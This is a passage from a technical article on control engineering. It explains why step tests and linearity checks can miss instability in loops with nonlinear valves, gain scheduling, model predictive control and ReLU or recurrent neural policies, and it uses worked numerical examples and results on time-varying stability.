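|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.18 | rise time 8 minutes, almost no overshoot |
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | rise time 2.4 minutes, 32 percent overshoot |
| 5 | 13.4 | 2.01 | oscillation that does not die out |

All three rows use the same controller. At an output of 1 it is usable, though it overshoots more than the power-station manual recommends. At 0.2 it is sluggish. At 5 it is barely unstable. A small oscillation takes about 19 hours to double, so the oscillation would look steady on a one-hour trace.

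An engineer who ran a step test only at 1 and assumed superposition would have expected 32 percent overshoot everywhere. So the objection holds for this loop, even though its controller is linear.

### What one gain margin can predict

The same engineer could have predicted the trouble at an output of 5 without testing there. The *upper gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise before the loop reaches the limit of stability. Slides from the University of Illinois define it as the smallest gain above 1 that puts a pole exactly on the boundary between decay and growth. At an output of 1, the margin is 2/0.6, or about 3.3. The engineer could find it in a simulation or a cautious experiment by raising the controller's gain from 0.15 until the oscillation stopped decaying, which happens at 0.5.

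According to the curve in the valve's data sheet, the valve's slope at an output $y$ is $y^{3/4}$ times its slope at 1. This ratio reaches the margin of 3.33 at $y = 4.98$, so the loop should become unstable at about five times the tested output.

If the plant is stable on its own, lowering the gain slows the loop but doesn't make it unstable, however small the gain becomes. An unstable plant needs a minimum gain to stabilize it, so its loop has a lower gain margin as well as an upper one, and a valve with too low a gain could make the loop unstable.

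The prediction works because the controller's gain is constant, so all the change in $k$ comes from the valve, whose curve the engineer can measure separately. If the controller's gain also varied with the state, as a neural policy's can, the engineer would have to multiply the valve's curve by the controller's, which would be unknown.

Even with a linear controller, the prediction rests on assumptions that can fail. The valve must follow its data sheet, which a worn or sticking valve will not do. The operating point must also move slowly compared with the loop, and the deviations around it must stay small. For example, the loop is stable at an output of 4.5, with a margin of 1.08. But a sudden jump from 1 to 4.5 may well overshoot past 4.98, and the engineer cannot tell from the margin whether the loop will settle afterwards. Finally, the prediction assumes that only the gain changes between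 operating points, but in many plants the lags and delays change too.

### When the flow changes the timing

An exercise in Schmidt, Johansson and colleagues (2012), *EL2620 Nonlinear Control*, describes a liquid that flows through a pipe of volume $V_d$ and then through a well-mixed tank of volume $V_m$. The controller sets the concentration at the pipe's inlet, $c_{in}$, and measures the concentration $c$ in the tank. With a flow $q$, the balance is

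$$V_m\frac{dc}{dt} = q\,\bigl(c_{in}(t-L) - c\bigr), \qquad L = \frac{V_d}{q}.$$

At a constant flow this is a linear plant with a gain of 1, a lag of $V_m/q$ and a *dead time* $L$, during which a change at the inlet has no effect on the tank. If the flow halves, the lag and the dead time both double, but the gain is still 1.

Let both volumes be 1 cubic metre and the normal flow 1 cubic metre a minute, and let the controller have only an integral term, with a gain of 0.4 per minute. A calculation like the one for the valve shows that the loop is stable only while this gain is below 1.135 times the flow. The gain margin is therefore 2.8 at normal flow and 1.4 at half flow, and the loop becomes unstable below 35 percent of normal flow. This happens because the plant responds more slowly as the flow falls, while the integral term still accumulates error at the same speed. The plant's gain does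 not change, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem.

The failure is still predictable, because the plant's dynamics depend on the flow in a simple way. Bernhardsson and Åström even eliminate it with a digital controller that takes one sample each time a fixed volume has passed, so at half the flow it samples half as often. The flow then cancels out of the sampled equations, leaving the same linear plant at every flow. They demonstrate the method at flows of 0.5, 1 and 2.

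### Gain scheduling

Engineers usually handle such predictable changes with *gain scheduling*, which adjusts the controller's settings according to a measured operating condition. They first used it in flight control, where an aircraft's response depends on its speed and altitude.

*Automatic Tuning and Adaptation* describes how to schedule controller settings for process plants. The engineer chooses a scheduling variable that tracks changes in the plant and divides its range into a few operating conditions. An automatic tuner then finds controller settings for each condition, and the engineer stores them in a table. Production rate is often a good scheduling variable because lags and dead times tend to be inversely proportional to it. A few sets of settings can bring a large improvement. The method cannot adjust for changes that no instrument measures, such as fouling or a shift in the raw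 material.

For the curved valve, Bernhardsson and Åström place a rough inverse of the valve curve between the controller and the valve. The inverse can be crude. Suppose it approximates $u^4$ by two straight lines, one from the origin to a flow of 3 at $u = 1.3$ and the other from there to 16 at $u = 2$. The combined slopes of the inverse and the valve at outputs of 0.2, 1 and 5 are then 0.52, 1.73 and 0.72, so they vary by a factor of 3.3, compared with 11 without the inverse. The engineer can double the controller's gain to 0.3 and keep a gain margin of at least 1.7 everywhere between 0.2 and 5. The margin is smallest at an output of about 2.9, where the two lines meet. None of the three tests was run at that output, but the engineer can find it by comparing the lines with the valve curve.

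Interpolation between tested conditions needs similar care. Schmidt and colleagues list the dead time in a car engine's fuel control as 300 milliseconds at 825 revolutions per minute, 215 at 1200 and 155 at 2000. A straight line between the first and last values would give 254 milliseconds at 1200 revolutions per minute instead of 215.

Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, call gain scheduling "divide and conquer" because it breaks a nonlinear design into linear ones. They add that safety certification often relies on linear methods, which gives engineers a reason beyond convenience to keep using them. The theory that justifies gain scheduling requires the loop to stay near its operating points and to move between them slowly. A scheduled loop that is stable at every constant setting can become unstable when the setting changes quickly. Leith and Leithead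 note that designers often invoke this theory but rarely work out how slow the movement must be for their own plant.

A scheduled controller is also nonlinear as a whole. Its gains depend on the operating condition, so doubling the inputs need not double its output, but the nonlinearity is in a table that an engineer can read.

### Model predictive control is nonlinear too

Model predictive control (MPC), which plans valve moves ahead, also breaks superposition. The Lund University slides show where its nonlinearity comes from. If the planner minimizes a sum of squared errors and control moves and has no limits to respect, the result is an ordinary linear controller. For a motor with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and target $r$, they calculate

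$$u = -2.77\,(x_1 - r) - 0.51\,x_2.$$

Once the planner has to keep $u$ between −1 and 1, this formula no longer holds everywhere.

*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) derives the optimal control law for linear plant models with squared costs and limits on inputs and states. The law is continuous and *piecewise affine*, meaning that the state space divides into flat-sided regions, and in each region the controller's output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. According to *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026), the number of regions grows exponentially with the planning horizon, the number of inputs and the number of constraints.

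In a one-step version for the tank, let $x$ be the level's signed distance from the setpoint in centimetres. Once a minute, the controller changes the level by $u$, so the next distance is $x + u$. It chooses $u$ to minimize $(x+u)^2 + u^2$, which balances the remaining error against the size of the move. Without limits, the solution is $u = -x/2$, which halves the error every minute. If the next level must also be within 1 cm of the setpoint, halving the error is enough only when $x$ is between −2 and 2. Above 2, the controller has to make a larger move, $u = 1 - x$. Below −2, by symmetry, $u = -1 - x$.

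The controller's local gain is 0.5 near the setpoint and 1 farther away. If an engineer starts the level 1 cm too high and then 2 cm too high, the second response is exactly twice the first, and the loop passes the check for linearity. From 6 cm too high, superposition predicts a controller move of −3 cm, but the actual move is −5 cm.

A neural network can compute exactly the same function. Many networks are built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), each of which outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. The tank's controller can be written as

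$$u = -\tfrac12 x - \tfrac12\max(0,\,x-2) + \tfrac12\max(0,\,-x-2),$$

and since $x = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, four such units are enough. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proved the general result that ReLU networks can represent any MPC law of this type exactly. They wanted a compact way to store it on small devices, because a table of all the regions can take too much memory.

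Whether a few step tests suffice therefore does not depend on whether machine learning was used. A PID controller still obeys superposition within its limits when reinforcement learning sets its gains, and constrained MPC violates superposition without any training. But apart from the tests, an engineer knows more about an MPC law than about a trained network. In the tank, the gain changes at 2 cm because someone wrote the 1 cm limit into the program. Li and You also note that standard MPC designs come with a proof that the loop returns to its operating point from a stated set of states, provided the model is right. An engineer who had the same four units only as a list of trained weights could still find the change at 2 cm by inspecting them, because there are only four units. In a network with thousands of weights and many inputs, the regions are far harder to list, and no written limit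 explains why the gain changes where it does.

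## How a neural policy's gain changes with the state

The tank's MPC law had two gains. A trained network usually has many more, so how much of the policy a step test covers depends on how widely the gain at the tested state applies.

### The policy's Jacobian

Write the policy as $u = \pi(x)$, where $x$ is the list of numbers the network receives and $u$ is its action. Close to a given state, a small change $\delta x$ in the inputs changes the action by about

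$$\delta u \approx J(x)\,\delta x.$$

$J(x)$ is the policy's *Jacobian*, a table of slopes with one row for each actuator and one column for each input. A PID controller's Jacobian is the same row of gains, $(k_p, k_i, k_d)$, at every state. A neural policy for the exchanger might receive the temperature error and the incoming flow. Its Jacobian could be (5, 0.2) at one state and (1, 0.6) at another. The first pair means 5 percent more valve travel per degree of error and 0.2 percent more per litre a minute of flow, and the second means 1 percent and 0.6 percent.

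To first order, the result of a small step test depends on the policy only through its slope near the operating point. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) uses the same first-order approximation to train walking policies whose local response corrects small deviations from a demonstrated movement.

A varying gain is often the reason for using a network. The loop with the curved valve, for example, would work better with a controller whose gain fell as the valve's slope rose. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) describes a task for which one linear law is not enough, in which a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. A controller designed around a linear model suits the balancing, but the learned policy does the whole task by applying different feedback laws in different parts of the state space.

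### Regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU is off when its output is zero and on otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, nothing nonlinear is left in the network. It computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which collapse into a single one:

$$u = W_r\,x + b_r.$$

The index $r$ labels the region of state space where this particular set of units is on. $W_r$ is the Jacobian everywhere in that region, and $b_r$ is a constant offset. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) obtains $W_r$ by setting the columns of the inactive units to zero and then multiplying the network's weight matrices together.

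At the boundary between two regions, a unit switches on or off, and the gain jumps while the action stays continuous. In a network with one hidden layer and one input, a unit with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $v$ adds $vw$ to the gain when it switches on, so one unit with large weights can change the gain a lot.

Cohan and colleagues point out that gain scheduling also produces piecewise-linear control laws. In a network, though, training sets both the boundaries and the gains, and the architecture hardly restricts them. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves that a finite ReLU network can represent any continuous piecewise-linear policy with finitely many pieces, including ones that would be disastrous on a given plant.

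### Smooth units and clipped outputs

Some networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, in place of the ReLU. It is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and its slope at $w$ is $1 - \tanh^2 w$. The policy $u = -\tanh(0.8x)$ therefore has no sharp boundaries, but its gain shrinks smoothly as $x$ moves away from 0. It is 0.8 at $x = 0$, 0.45 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.03 at 3.

Many policies also limit their output to what the actuator can deliver. The pendulum policy in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* clips its output at 10 volts, so its gain is exactly zero beyond that point. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) passes the output through a tanh instead, which has a similar effect but makes the transition smooth.

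The engineer knows the actuator's limits, but the weights determine where the network's tanh units level off, so the policy's gain can drop sharply while the actuator still has most of its range left.

### A loop that passes the superposition check and then diverges

The following plant has one state variable, the deviation $x$ from the setpoint. One sample later the deviation is

$$x^+ = 1.2\,x + u + d,$$

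where $d$ is a load. Without control, a deviation grows by 20 percent per sample. The policy is a network with two ReLUs plus a direct linear term:

$$u = -0.8\,x + 0.7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 0.7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

Between −1 and 1 both units are off and the policy is simply $u = -0.8x$. Above 1 the first unit is on, and the policy becomes $u = -0.1x - 0.7$. Substituting these into the plant gives

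$$x^+ = 0.4\,x + d \quad (-1 \le x \le 1), \qquad x^+ = 1.1\,x - 0.7 + d \quad (x > 1).$$

The loop below −1 mirrors the loop above 1. This plant needs a controller gain of more than 0.2 to stay stable, but the gain outside the middle region is only 0.1.

Suppose an engineer tests the loop from rest with a load step of 0.3, then repeats the test at twice the size, as the linearity check requires. The last two columns give the results for a slightly larger load, first with this policy and then with the purely linear policy $u = -0.8x$.

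| Sample | Load 0.3 | Load 0.6 | Load 0.7, neural policy | Load 0.7, linear policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.840 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.468 | 0.936 | 1.092 | 1.092 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.974 | 1.201 | 1.137 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2.128 | 1.167 |
| 30 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 14.3 | 1.167 |

The second trace is exactly twice the first at every sample, so the loop passes the test. Superposition predicts that under a load of 0.7 the deviation will settle at 1.17, and with the linear policy it does. With the neural policy the deviation grows by 10 percent per sample indefinitely, although the load is only a sixth larger than one the loop had just handled.

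The equations explain why. In the region above 1, the loop has a balance point where $x^+ = x$, at

$$x = 7 - 10\,d.$$

Below the balance point, the state falls back towards the setpoint, and above it the state runs away. With no load, the balance point is at 7. A load of 0.3 lowers it to 4, and a load of 0.6 lowers it to 1, which is where the loop settles. With a load of 0.7, there is no balance point above 1, so nothing stops the state from growing.

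On real equipment, the test at 0.6 would probably reveal the same growth, because any noise that lifted the state above 1 would start it. But tests with loads of 0.25 and 0.5 would not reveal it. The state settles at 0.42 and 0.83, again an exact doubling, and random load changes of up to 0.1 per sample would never push it out of the middle region.

Whether the neural policy recovers also depends on the starting state. With no load, a deviation of 4 shrinks slowly, to 3.7, 3.37 and 3.01 in the first three samples, and first falls below 1 at the eighth. A deviation of 8 grows to 8.1, 8.21 and 8.33 and keeps growing. The policy recovers only from starts between −7 and 7, which is its region of attraction. The linear policy reduces a deviation of 8 to 3.2, 1.28 and 0.51 in three samples.

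If a step of twice the size gives twice the response, the linearity check therefore shows only that the gain was constant over the states that both tests visited. A ReLU policy's next linear region may begin just past the largest recorded state, and no trace taken inside the tested region would show it.

Step tests give slightly more warning when the network is smooth. On the same plant, the policy $u = -\tanh(0.8x)$ settles at 0.168 after a load of 0.1 and at 0.345 after a load of 0.2, which is 2.6 percent more than double. Most engineers would attribute that difference to noise. Yet the loop diverges for any load above 0.54, although superposition predicts a steady deviation of 0.9 at that load.

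### How many regions a trained policy has

The policy in the example has three regions, the most that two ReLUs with one input can produce in a single layer. Deeper networks can have far more. Two ReLUs are enough to fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second identical layer folds the result again, which gives four straight pieces. Ten layers give 1,024 pieces from 20 units, whereas a single layer of 20 units gives at most 21. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) proved in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that, for any number of inputs, the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

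Ordinary networks come nowhere near this maximum, because repeated folding requires precisely coordinated weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number for networks with random weights. With $N$ units and $n$ inputs, and $N$ much larger than $n$, a typical network has roughly

$$\frac{N^n}{n!}$$

regions, however many layers it has. When they trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, the count changed little.

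The pendulum policy in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* is tiny by current standards, with 4 inputs and 46 ReLUs, but the formula still gives about 190,000 regions. The number of inputs matters more than the number of units because it is the exponent.

Cohan and colleagues counted the regions that control policies pass through. They trained networks of 32 to 192 units, in 18 different shapes, to drive four simulated walking and swimming robots. During training, the number of boundary crossings along the final policy's own path rose by only about 50 percent. Paths produced by random actions crossed boundaries about as densely, even though they passed through states the trained policy is unlikely to visit. The gain therefore changes about as often in those states as in familiar ones, although one might expect training to concentrate small regions along the paths a policy uses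 most, where fine control is most useful. The experiments covered mostly cyclic movements and two training algorithms, so process controllers may differ, although a simulated lunar lander gave similar results.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely the boundaries lie near the training data. They show that this density limits how much the network's output can vary over the data, and they link training to lower densities. This suggests that a well-trained policy may behave quite simply in familiar conditions, so step tests there would look good. However, their measure is an average over the data, so it does not cover states missing from the data.

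The gains in the untested regions matter more than the number of regions, and those gains depend on training. Thousands of neighbouring regions can have nearly the same gain and together approximate a smooth curve, while the policy in the example above failed with only three.

### What training leaves undetermined

Replace the weight 0.7 in the example by an unknown $c$:

$$u = -0.8\,x + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

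Suppose every state in training lies between −1 and 1. Both units then output zero throughout training, so $c$ does not affect the reward. The gradient used to update $c$ is therefore zero, and $c$ keeps its random initial value. The table shows the effect of four such values with no load.

| Weight $c$ | Loop above 1 | Starting deviations that recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x^+ = 0.4x$ | all |
| 0.5 | $x^+ = 0.9x - 0.5$ | all |
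| 0.7 | $x^+ = 1.1x - 0.7$ | smaller than 7 |
| −3 | $x^+ = -2.6x + 3$ | smaller than 1.875 |

These four policies have the same training reward and the same trace in every step test that keeps the state within 1. The policy with $c = -3$ overcorrects, and the state swings from side to side in growing jumps. This is the opposite of the failure with $c = 0.7$.

The gain is less arbitrary than this in larger networks, because most of their units are active for at least some training states. The gain in an unvisited region is then a by-product of fitting the visited ones. It may be reasonable, but training did not test whether it suits the plant there.

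Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, work out the effect of sparse data exactly for a similar plant. All the units in their network switch at zero, so the policy has just two gains, $K_1$ for positive states and $K_2$ for negative ones. The gradient for each gain is

$$g_i = 2\,d_i\,R_i\,(K_i - \hat K_i),$$

where $\hat K_i$ is the value towards which training pushes the gain, $R_i$ is a positive factor that depends on the costs, and $d_i$ adds up the squared deviations on that side of zero, with later ones counting less. If the loop spends little time on one side, $d_i$ is small and the correction is weak. If all trials start above zero and the loop never overshoots, $d_2$ is zero and nothing corrects $K_2$.

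A ReLU network can learn a constant gain, provided the data cover the states where the gain could vary. In the same analysis, Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe assume that trials start on both sides and that training begins from a linear controller that already stabilizes the plant. They prove that both gains then very probably converge to the same optimal value if the network is wide enough and the training steps are small enough, which makes the trained network an ordinary linear controller.

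In process control, it is hard to collect training data that covers the full range of states. In *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023) trained policies to control the level in a pair of water tanks. Random noise added to the actions, the usual way to explore, averages out and barely moves the level. Changing the setpoint would move the level under a PI controller, but an untrained network has not yet learned to follow the setpoint. The early data therefore come from a narrow range of levels. The researchers widened this range by adding the output of a simple, untuned controller to the network's output from the start of training.

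Their second finding concerns one of the network's inputs, the integral (running total) of the error. A policy trained on one fixed simulation typically ignored this input and learned the right pump voltage for each setpoint instead, and the integral's column in the Jacobian was practically zero. Such a policy can track perfectly on the simulated plant, so a step test there would show no steady error. If the plant later changes, a steady error can appear that integral action would have removed, and the earlier test would not reveal this risk. Training on many slightly different simulations made the network use the integral.

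Designers can also constrain the gain directly. Quartz and colleagues estimate a linear model from data gathered near the operating point, calculate the best linear gain for it, and add a term to the training objective that pulls the policy's Jacobian towards this gain. This controls the response to small deviations, which is also what a small step test measures, but only the reward shapes the gain farther out. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) applies a stricter constraint in a controller for simulated characters. The network receives only the desired motion and outputs a feedback matrix that multiplies the current state. The gain can therefore change with the desired motion, but not with the character's deviation from it.

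### Policies with memory

A *recurrent* policy keeps a hidden state $h$, a set of internal numbers that it updates at every sample. Its action depends on both the current measurement and $h$, so past measurements also affect the action.

Memory alone does not break superposition. The running total in a PID controller is also memory, and *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) treats such a controller as a small network with three weights. The difficulty begins when the update of the memory is nonlinear. Take the plant from the example with the linear policy, and add one hidden unit:

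$$h^+ = \tanh(2h + x), \qquad u = -0.8\,x + 0.1\,h.$$

The unit reinforces its own value, so it behaves like a switch that stays near either 1 or −1. The loop therefore has two stable operating points, one 0.16 above the setpoint and one 0.16 below it. If the loop starts at the upper point, it returns there after a load of −0.3 ends. A load of −0.5 that lasts long enough flips the switch, and the loop settles at the lower point and stays there. Step tests with loads of up to 0.3 would show a well-behaved loop with a small constant offset, but the sign of that offset would depend on a disturbance that may have ended weeks earlier.

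Before a step test of a recurrent policy, the engineer should therefore bring both the plant and the hidden state to a known condition. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the two as one system. They trained recurrent policies on mazes and video games and let the hidden state carry over whenever the game restarted. In the trained policies, the hidden state settled into a repeating cycle and returned to that cycle after a disturbance, while in untrained networks small differences grew. But the trained policies had different cycles for different kinds of behaviour, so the engineer can infer little about the response in one cycle from a test in another.

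### Computing the gains instead of testing them

An engineer who has the network's weights can use software to compute the Jacobian at any state in a fraction of a second, far more accurately than a step test could measure it. This raises the question of why anyone should test for the gain at all.

The objection is correct for the policy by itself. In the worked example it also holds for the loop, because the boundary at 7 came from the weights and the plant's equation, without any tests. But the calculation needed that equation. If an uncontrolled deviation shrank by 10 percent per sample instead of growing by 20 percent, the policy's Jacobian would be the same, but the policy would bring the state back from anywhere.

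*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* shows the same thing with a trained network. Xu and Tran simulated one policy, with fixed weights, on two models of the pendulum from about 81,000 starting states. The policy succeeded from 33 percent of them on the simplified linear model used in training and from 20 percent on a more detailed model. The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how the starting states were chosen, but only the plant differed between the two sets of simulations.

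Ger and Barak (2025) found in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* that even a close match between two policies does not guarantee similar closed-loop behavior. They trained a recurrent network to imitate the outputs of another that could already steer a moving mass to a target. For part of the training, the network's imitation kept improving while its closed-loop performance became sharply worse. To judge stability in a linear version, they had to analyze the equations of the mass and the network as one system.

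A Jacobian also describes only the region in which it was computed. At $x = 0$ the example policy has a gain of 0.8, which gives no indication that the gain is 0.1 beyond 1. The engineer could try to list every region, but there is probably no efficient way to do this in general. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that even counting the regions is #P-hard with just one hidden layer, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and a particular policy may be much easier to analyse.

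Even a complete list of gains would leave out the offsets and the path of the state. In the example, the local gain is 0.1 at both $x = 4$ and $x = 8$, yet the loop recovers from 4 and diverges from 8. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) therefore looks for a proof that the closed loop, including the plant, is stable over a bounded set of states. The proof assumes that the whole loop, like the policy, consists of linear pieces.

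## Why passing at every tested operating point does not prove the whole loop

Suppose the exchanger's neural policy passes at nine operating points, one for each combination of three flows and three sea temperatures. Each pass is good evidence that the loop is stable close to that point. But these passes don't prove that the loop is stable throughout the range, and even passing at every possible operating point wouldn't prove it.

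### What a stable linearization guarantees

The basic result is a theorem that engineers call *Lyapunov's indirect method*. Measure the state $x$ from an operating point and write the loop as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + g(x).$$

The matrix $A$ contains the loop's slopes at the operating point, so $Ax$ is the linearization. The remainder $g(x)$ must shrink faster than $x$ near zero. In the version that Lund University teaches, the operating point is stable if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, and unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. These eigenvalues are the exponents introduced earlier as the poles of a linear loop. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the linearization is not enough to determine whether the operating point is stable.

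So a stable linearization does prove something about the nonlinear loop. What it leaves out is the distance. Course notes from Stanford University define local stability by the existence of some radius $r > 0$ such that the loop returns from every starting state within $r$. The definition does not say how large $r$ is. Take the earlier example with an adjustable cubic term:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + c\,x^3.$$

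The linearization is $-x$ for every $c$, but the region of attraction ends at $1/\sqrt{c}$, which is 1 when $c$ is 1, 0.1 when $c$ is 100 and 0.01 when $c$ is 10,000. If the starting deviation is small enough, all three loops give practically the same trace, $e^{-t}$.

A small test cannot supply the theorem's radius $r$. The proof uses a quadratic measure of the deviation, $V(x)$, which the linear part of the loop always reduces. The remainder $g$ may act to increase $V$, but $V$ still decreases as long as the size of $g(x)$ is below some small fraction of the size of $x$. The radius $r$ is the distance up to which this holds. Calculating it requires a bound on the size of $g$ over a whole region, but engineers are usually advised to keep a test step so small that $g$ has no noticeable effect.

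The theorem applies directly to a loop with a neural policy if the loop has a linearization at the operating point. A policy made of tanh units has one everywhere. A ReLU policy has one unless a boundary between two of its linear regions passes through the operating point. In the network that Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe analyzed, every unit switches at zero, so the network has two different slopes there and the theorem does not apply. For a recurrent policy, $x$ has to include the hidden state.

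### Stable at every fixed condition, unstable in motion

Nine passes therefore give nine neighbourhoods of unknown size, and each guarantee holds only while the operating condition stays put. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, explain why a gain-scheduled loop can therefore become unstable when its setting changes quickly. Their best-known example has a plant with a parameter $p$ that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

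$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} + 0.2\,\frac{dy}{dt} + \left(1 + \frac{p}{2}\right) y = u.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with very little friction, where $p$ changes the spring's stiffness. MathWorks' *Gain-Scheduled LQG Controller* reproduces the example with a controller that receives $p$ continuously and adjusts to it. At every fixed $p$, the setpoint response has no overshoot and no steady error, and settles in less than a second. Bernhardsson and Åström, who plot the same loop, note that the curves for different values of $p$ coincide. Despite these results at fixed $p$, the loop is unstable when $p$ varies as $\cos 2t$.

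The explanation is a cancellation like the one in the earlier unstable example. The controller cancels the plant's resonance instead of damping it. A setpoint step therefore doesn't excite the resonance, but it is still in the loop. At a fixed $p$ it dies out as $e^{-0.1t}$. Bernhardsson and Åström point out that the plant on its own becomes unstable when $p = \cos 2t$. The spring then stiffens and softens twice in every swing, which adds energy to the motion, much as a child gains height on a swing by standing and squatting. By the usual approximation for such equations, this alone would make the swing grow as $e^{0.125t}$. Friction multiplies this by $e^{-0.1t}$, so the swing grows as $e^{0.025t}$, or about twelvefold in 100 seconds.

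$p$ completes a cycle in about three seconds. That looks slow enough for gain scheduling in the traces, where the setpoint response settles in under one second, but it is fast compared with the hidden resonance, which takes more than six seconds per swing and about seven to lose half its amplitude. A load test with $p$ frozen would have hinted at the resonance, because if the cancellation is exact, a unit load step leaves a ringing of about 0.1 that fades at this slow rate. The loop would still have passed as stable at every frozen $p$.

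MathWorks also ran the loop for ten seconds with $p = \cos 0.02t$ and got a response much like the frozen ones. But $p$ fell only from 1 to 0.98 in that time, so the run was nearly a frozen test itself. The case for slow variation rests on a theorem, which is easier to follow after an example that can be worked out by hand.

### How growth phases can join up

In this example the loop has two state variables and obeys $dx/dt = A(t)\,x$, with

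$$A(t) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 + a\cos^2 t & 1 - a\sin t\cos t \\ -1 - a\sin t\cos t & -1 + a\sin^2 t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix combines three effects. It shrinks the state at rate 1, turns it clockwise at 1 radian per unit of time, and pushes it outward with gain $a$ along the line in the direction $(\cos t, -\sin t)$. That line also turns clockwise at the same speed.

When $a = 1.5$ and the line is frozen in any position, the eigenvalues are $-0.25 \pm 0.66i$, so every frozen loop is stable and decays at the same rate. A state that starts on the line at a distance of 1 is first pushed outward, reaching 1.37 after 1.2 units of time. By then it has turned away from the line, and its distance starts to shrink.

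When the line turns as well, the state never leaves it. The outward push of 1.5 exceeds the shrinking rate of 1 all the time, and the state grows as

$$x(t) = e^{0.5t}\,(\cos t,\, -\sin t).$$

After 10 units of time the distance is 148 times what it was at the start.

Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, explain a family of such examples using a rotating frame. Here the frame turns with the line, so the matrix becomes constant, with a growth rate of 0.5 along the line and a decay rate of 1 across it. They prove that motion can make the whole loop unstable only if some frozen loop lets the distance grow for a while from some starting state. In a system with two state variables, if a frozen loop allows this temporary growth, there is always a range of turning speeds that makes the whole loop unstable.

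By their formula, the loop for $a = 1.5$ is unstable when the line turns clockwise at between 0.29 and 1.71 radians per unit of time. It is stable at slower and faster clockwise speeds, and at any anticlockwise speed. An engineer who tests the loop with a moving condition therefore cannot assume that slower motion is safer, or that the result for one direction holds for the other.

The moving loop can be unstable even when no frozen loop oscillates. In an example by Vinograd that Josić and Rosenbaum discuss, each frozen loop has only the decaying terms $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-10t}$, but the moving loop grows as $e^{2t}$. They also describe an example by Wu in which every frozen loop is unstable and the moving loop is stable, so frozen tests can wrongly predict instability as well as stability.

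### How slow is slow enough

Shamma and Athans give a condition under which frozen stability does carry over. Suppose that in every frozen loop a deviation never exceeds $m\,e^{-\lambda t}$ times its initial size. The number $\lambda$ is the decay rate, and $m$ allows for temporary growth. Suppose also that the matrix $A(t)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of time. If, for some $\eta$ between 0 and $\lambda$,

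$$L \le \frac{(\lambda - \eta)^2}{4\,m\ln m},$$

then deviations in the moving loop never exceed $m\,e^{-\eta t}$ times their initial size. The loop keeps its stability but may decay more slowly.

The proof divides time into intervals of length $2\ln m/(\lambda - \eta)$ and treats the matrix as constant within each. An interval is long enough for the decay to offset a temporary $m$-fold growth, and the limit on $L$ keeps the matrix from changing much in that time. The operating condition can therefore vary widely, as long as it changes slowly. If $m$ is 1, deviations never grow in any frozen loop, $\ln m$ is zero, and the operating condition may change at any speed.

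In the example above, $\lambda$ is 0.25, $m$ is 2.65, and $L$ is 1.5 times the turning speed. The theorem guarantees stability for turning speeds up to about 0.004, while the true limit is 0.29. The guaranteed limit is about 70 times too low because the theorem allows for a worst case in which every growth phase leads straight into the next, which does not happen at low speeds. A plant engineer who applied the theorem to a real loop might have to forbid safe changes of flow.

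The result also depends on how the controller stores its memory, which Shamma and Athans say designers have traditionally ignored. One program for a scheduled integral term keeps a running total of the error and multiplies it by the current gain. Another multiplies each new error by the gain before adding it to the total. At a fixed gain, the two programs give identical outputs in every test. But if the error has accumulated to 10 degree-minutes at a gain of 1 percent per degree-minute, and the schedule then raises the gain to 2 percent per degree-minute, the first program's output jumps from 10 to 20 percent while the second program's output stays at 10 percent.

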